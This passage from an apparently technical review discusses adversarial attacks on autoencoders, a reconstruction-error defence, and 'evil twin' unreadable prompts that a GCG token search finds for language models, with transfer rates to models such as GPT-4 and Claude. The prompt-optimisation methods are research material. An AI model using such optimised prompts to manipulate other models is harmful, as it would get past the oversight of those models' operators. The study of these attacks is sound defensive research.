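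Exact collisions also matter for world models, which encode an observation and use the code to predict the result of an action. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) bases much of its theory on pairs of observations with the same code. For any given action, a world model has to make the same prediction for both observations, even if the right predictions differ.

### Comparing the input with its reconstruction

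Measuring the reconstruction error of the altered image $x'$ is enough to expose most of the attacks by Sun and colleagues. The triangle inequality shows how large this error has to be. One way to get from $x'$ to its reconstruction is to go first to the original image $x$, then to the reconstruction of $x$, and finally to the reconstruction of $x'$. Since no leg can shorten the route by more than its own length,

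$$\|x' - G(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x' - x\| - \|x - G(x)\| - \|G(x) - G(x')\|$$

For the image-space attack on MNIST, this gives

$$0.611 - 0.099 - 0.059 = 0.453$$

The average error of the altered images is therefore at least 0.453, compared with 0.099 for ordinary digits. The same calculation gives at least 0.213 for SVHN, 0.239 for CelebA and 0.169 for the code-space attack on SVHN. Each of these minimums is 4.6 to 6 times the ordinary error for that dataset.

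For the code-space attack on MNIST, the result is only 0.019. The true error could be anywhere from 0.019 to 0.407, so the published averages don't show whether the attack would go unnoticed.

The calculation assumes that all three averages cover the same images, because the inequality holds for each image and therefore for averages over one set. But Sun and colleagues may have measured the ordinary error on a whole test set and attacked only some of those images. If the attacked digits were unusually hard to reconstruct, with an error of 0.15 instead of 0.099, the minimum for MNIST would fall to 0.402. A large average error also does not mean that every altered image has a large error.

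The inequality limits even attackers who know about this defence, although such attackers defeat many others. Suppose the VAE's user rejects any digit with a reconstruction error above 0.2, and the original digit has the average error of 0.099. If the attacker wants the output to change by no more than 0.059, the input can change by at most 0.2 + 0.099 + 0.059 = 0.358 without being rejected, however good the attacker's optimiser is. That is still enough to turn one digit into another, so the check rules out replacing the digit with noise but not every meaningful change.

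### The same check against Type II attacks

The check also detects strong Type II attacks, in which the output moves much further than the input. If the input changes by $a$, the output changes by $b$ and the ordinary error is $r$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x' - G(x')\| \;\ge\; |a - b| - r$$

Suppose a Type II attack changes a digit by 0.1 and its reconstruction by 0.5. If the reconstruction error is normally 0.099, the error after the attack is at least 0.301, about three times as large. If the reconstruction changes by only 0.25, the minimum error is 0.051, and a check on reconstruction error may miss the attack.

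The guarantee is therefore weak on MNIST, where reconstructions are fairly inaccurate, and stronger for a model with a lower ordinary error, such as the SVHN model. In practice the check should work better than the minimum suggests, because if the VAE turns a "1" into a clean "0", the error is roughly the distance between a "1" and a "0".

Work on detecting AI-generated pictures supports the claim that small changes can raise the reconstruction error. Some detectors rely on the assumption that an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs generated pictures better than real photographs. One attack in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* maximises the LPIPS distance between an altered image and its own reconstruction, while limiting the change to each pixel. A large error would make such a detector classify a generated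 picture as real, but a defence that uses the error to detect attacks would flag the same picture.

This also means an attacker could cause false alarms on purpose. Unusual but genuine pictures can cause false alarms too, because an autoencoder may reconstruct such pictures badly.

The check doesn't apply to the StyleGAN attack, since a GAN's output isn't meant to resemble its input.

### Is it wrong to turn noise into a digit?

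If a person can still make out a "1" behind the noise in a picture, the VAE's clean "1" is a useful output, as it would be from a denoising autoencoder. But if nothing of the digit remains, there is no good reason to return a "1" instead of a "7".

Sun and colleagues describe their altered images as meaningless, but do not report asking people what they see in them. They mainly argue that because people use autoencoders to compress and transmit information, a malicious image could arrive as something quite different from what was sent. They also think Type I examples can reveal weaknesses and help make models more robust.

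Reconstructing a noise image as a digit is more plausibly a flaw in a VAE built for compression than in one built to clean up digits, because a codec should preserve noise if the sender transmits it. Even then, the error does little harm in itself. The attack would be more dangerous if the altered input were a meaningful picture, such as a forged document that the VAE reconstructs as the genuine one, because anyone who inspected only the reconstruction would miss the forgery.

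Later work on privacy provides better evidence that such images are more than noisy pictures that the model denoises. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* uses a generator $K$ trained to copy its input. For a face $x$, the method searches for an altered image $x'$ that looks like noise but that $K$ turns back into the face. One part of the loss is $\|x - K(x')\|^2$. Another makes the brightness of small blocks more uniform, which removes visible outlines. The last keeps the output of a face-recognition network almost unchanged.

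Structural similarity to the original faces was about 0.03 for the noise-like images and about 0.9 for the restored faces. The owner can store the noise-like images online and keep the generator as a private key.

To test the key, the researchers trained 16 generators with the same design, data and settings but different random starting weights. They hid faces with each generator and tried to restore them with the others, but this failed. If the altered image still contained a face that ordinary denoising could uncover, another generator with the same training should have recovered at least part of it. This suggests that the attack relies on details of one network's weights. The generators weren't VAEs, though, and the attack included a term to remove visible traces, so the same test on Sun and colleagues' images might turn out differently. That test would need only a second VAE trained from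 different starting weights.

Restoring the faces does not require exact pixel values either. In one test, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels out of 255 reduced the similarity of the restored faces from 0.93 to 0.81. However, someone who obtains many pairs of original and hidden images made with one generator can train a network to reverse that generator's protection.

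### Later Type I attacks

Most later work on Type I attacks has returned to classifiers. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Type-I Generative Adversarial Attack*, trained a GAN to turn images of one class into images of another while keeping the attacked classifier's internal features similar. The trained generator produces each altered image without a new search. They report that this is 60 times as fast as the earlier optimisation-based method.

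On MNIST, the three attacked classifiers kept the original label for 97% to 98% of the altered images. Tang and colleagues' method reached similar rates. These figures don't measure whether people agreed that the images now showed another class.

He et al. describe a more harmful use, in which someone changes an ordinary picture into unlawful content that a platform's automatic filter still labels as harmless. They write that researchers have paid little attention to Type I attacks and have proposed no defences specifically against them. The reconstruction check alone cannot protect a classifier, because a classifier returns only a label, with no reconstruction to compare with the picture.

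## Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

The Type I attacks on VAEs and StyleGAN used very different inputs to get nearly the same output. Similarly, models that take text as input can respond in much the same way to an ordinary request and to a prompt that looks like gibberish.

### A hidden vocabulary in DALL-E 2?

Daras and Dimakis (2022) made an early claim of this kind in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They asked DALL-E 2, an OpenAI text-to-image generator that was bad at drawing legible text, for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then used the garbled subtitles as new prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and they concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

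The effect was unreliable in their own tests. A second phrase, which they translated as "bugs", produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures. The bird phrase worked better, but it sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style. Some garbled subtitles produced unrelated pictures, and phrases that worked consistently were hard to find.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offers a simpler explanation. The bird phrase resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, and the model splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces that it may recognise. Millière also built new words from pieces of words in several languages, and these consistently produced particular kinds of picture. On this account, DALL-E 2 was reacting to fragments of real languages rather than using a secret one.

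### Searching for a twin

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) directly measured the similarity of language models' outputs. For a readable prompt $p^*$, they searched for an unreadable prompt $p$ that makes the model give similar responses. They call $p$ an evil twin.

A language model assigns a probability $P(y|p)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $p$. The distance $d$ between two prompts is the KL divergence between their distributions of responses, $\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot|p^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot|p))$. There are far too many possible responses to calculate this exactly. Melamed and colleagues therefore sampled $n$ responses to the original prompt and averaged the difference in log-probability:

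$$\hat d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(y_i|p^*) - \log P(y_i|p)\big]$$

Suppose the original prompt makes a model answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while a possible twin gives 70% and 30%. With natural logarithms, each "yes" contributes ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134 and each "no" contributes ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405. The exact distance is

$$0.8 \times 0.134 - 0.2 \times 0.405 = 0.026$$

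Ten samples with eight "yes" answers give the same value. Ten samples with seven give an estimate of −0.028. A true KL divergence is never negative, so a small sample can be misleading. Melamed and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. A worse candidate that answers "yes" only 10% of the time has a distance of 1.36.

The first term in the estimate does not depend on $p$, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the sampled responses most likely. It can't adjust a prompt gradually, as an attack on an image adjusts pixels, because a prompt consists of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Melamed and colleagues used a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG):

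1. For each position in the prompt, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most.
2. Try a random selection of these replacements, changing one token at a time, and calculate the actual loss for each.
3. Keep the best prompt and repeat.

A cold-start search begins with arbitrary tokens, while a warm-start search begins with a readable prompt that GPT-4 suggested after seeing the 100 responses.

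### How close the twins came

The main experiment used 100 prompts and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The table compares GPT-4's suggestions with the twins that the search made from them. The first twin is "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

| Original prompt | Distance, GPT-4's suggestion | Distance, twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |
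| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| When were atomic weapons first used? | 28.3 | 4.4 |
| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.9 |

Across all 100 prompts, warm-start twins were closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestions 92% of the time, compared with only 54% for cold-start twins. The search failed on some prompts, such as the last one in the table.

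A distance of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 81 times as likely after the original prompt as after the twin, since $e^{4.4} \approx 81$. This factor builds up over the whole response, so for a response of 200 tokens it amounts to about 2% per token. For GPT-4's suggestion about star formation, the whole-response factor is about 12 million.

Even so, the KL divergence guarantees little about how much the two distributions overlap. Melamed and colleagues point out that it limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of responses. For a KL divergence of $d$, that limit is $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is uninformative when $d$ is above 2 because the total variation distance can never exceed 1. The KL divergence can also be small when the twin often produces something else. A twin that copied the original half the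 time and gave unrelated answers otherwise would have a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69.

GPT-4's suggestions are also a weak baseline, because GPT-4 never saw the original prompt and could not test its suggestions on Vicuna. Its suggestions for the question about atomic weapons had distances of 28.3, 12.3 and 6.3. The twin's distance of 4.4 is a much smaller improvement on the best of these than on the worst.

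### Twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start twins from Vicuna to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt. A score of 3 means the response answered it faithfully, and 1 means it did not answer it at all. The table shows how many twins received each score for some of the models.

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
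| Vicuna-7B (source of the twins) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Prompts fitted to a single small model transfer strikingly well, but the warm start probably helped, because many twins still contain useful English words. One differs from a clear question by a single misspelt word. The ratings also lack a baseline for the readable prompts.

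A separate experiment used cold starts on Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Twins from the smallest model (70 million parameters) had an average distance of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Twins from the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. Transfer therefore worked better from large models to small ones, but these distances are much greater than those of the best twins on Vicuna.

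### Why gibberish can work

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took such prompts apart. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B continue with exactly the same few words as a passage from Wikipedia did, and studied 208 that succeeded. They found four kinds of token:

- The last token has the most influence and often leads naturally into the continuation.
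- Keywords are loosely related to the continuation and have few substitutes.
- Fillers have to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do just as well.
- Some tokens have no effect on the continuation and can be deleted. At least one such token appeared in 73% of the prompts.

Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation, so this insensitivity is not limited to gibberish. But they checked only the most likely continuation, about eight tokens long, and deleting a word could still have changed the probabilities of other responses.

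This may explain an apparent conflict with Melamed and colleagues, who replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word and found that twins were generally more sensitive to this than readable prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token, so they had a much better chance of finding a harmless one.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined the internal activations of 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could easily use these activations to tell unreadable twins from readable prompts. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few. The model therefore doesn't simply translate the gibberish into the original request at the start. In image codec collisions, by contrast,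 two pictures have exactly the same code. However, the comparison included pairs with distances of up to 10, so some were not very close twins.

None of this explains why the search returns gibberish instead of a good paraphrase. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the usual objective simply ignores how likely a prompt is as text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token prompts, and hardly any of them are sentences. They add a term for the prompt's own probability, where $q$ is the prompt and $a$ the desired answer:

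$$\min_q \; -\log P(a|q) - \log P(q)$$

The test used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. GCG without the extra term found prompts that often made the answer more likely than the real question did, but they were almost never fluent, and adding the term was not enough to fix this. A random sampling method that started from a plausible question found much more fluent prompts, and the model was only slightly less confident in the answer than it was with the real questions. Unreadable prompts are therefore partly a product of the search method, and their existence doesn't mean that models generally respond better to unreadable text.

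### Do newer models still respond to unnatural text?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of passages that two small models could translate back into the originals. They then gave other models each garbled passage followed by a readable question. One set of passages described invented things, so that a model could not answer from memory, and the other contained simple arithmetic problems. The search started from the original words in random order with exclamation marks inserted, and the table includes these shuffled passages as a baseline.

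| Model | Task | Original | Shuffled | Garbled by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Invented facts | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B | Arithmetic | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Invented facts | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The search clearly added something that the shuffled words lacked. But the garbled passages still contained many of the original words, and the method worked much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. They conclude that models pick out the keywords and use the question to infer how the keywords fit together. The lower arithmetic scores fit this explanation, because arithmetic problems depend on which number belongs to which object.

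More recent models can also read text that people struggle with. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents into a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered questions about the compressed texts accurately, while university students did worse than with the originals. Models could often read one another's versions. On one set of questions, Gemini's accuracy was 97% with the original text, 93% with GPT-5.4's version and 77% with a Kimi model's version.

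This is weaker evidence of excessive invariance than an evil twin. The compressed text is supposed to keep the meaning, so a model that interprets it correctly is not making an error.

Newer models are also sensitive to some changes in their input. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that leading commercial models lose about as much accuracy as open ones when someone alters the prompt, which is closer to a Type II failure. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) reports that breaking up some of the words in a text did more harm than separating every character, so the harm does not grow steadily with the damage. A possible reason is that models process nearly normal text word by word and heavily broken text character by character, and do badly in between.

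Models can also get the gist of a text without recovering its exact wording. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled expressions that have only one conventional order. The models frequently explained the meaning but failed to restore the order, which people can often do.

A model may also answer a damaged text correctly because the test contains cues to the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen in training. All eight language models kept more of their performance on items that imitated a familiar test than on items without that test's cues. The models could apparently use these cues instead of the missing words.

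### How different are two prompts?

RMSD gives at least a rough measure of how much an image has changed, but text has no equivalent. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a good paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. A convincing Type I example therefore needs a second prompt that people would understand differently or not at all.

Researchers have used several substitutes for a distance:

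| Work | Evidence that the input changed | Evidence that the output stayed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Examples of twins | KL divergence, and GPT-4's ratings on other models |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Word pairs that rarely or never occur in normal text | Identical continuation |
| Duan and colleagues | Examples of garbled passages | Correct answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Perplexity, a readability score and human readers | Correct answers |

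Counting shared tokens is the simplest method, but it misses related words in other languages. The cold-start twin for the question about atomic weapons contains almost no English, but it includes the Spanish word for "when" and most of a Russian word for "used".

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 7.7 for the original documents to 109 for Zhu and colleagues' compressed versions. The compressed text is therefore unusual, but a person may still be able to read it.

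Human judgement is the most direct test of whether a prompt is readable, but Zhu and colleagues used only ten passages and 30 questions. Rakotonirina and colleagues labelled the tokens that seemed important in their own machine-generated prompts. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the prompts were not completely unreadable. But the labellers could see the continuation, which makes the task much easier.

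Melamed and colleagues rely on examples to show that their twins are unintelligible. A better test would be to show people the twins without the original prompts and ask what each one means. Many readers might guess that "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" has something to do with how stars form. If so, that twin is closer to a badly misspelt question than to the noise images that a VAE reconstructs as digits.
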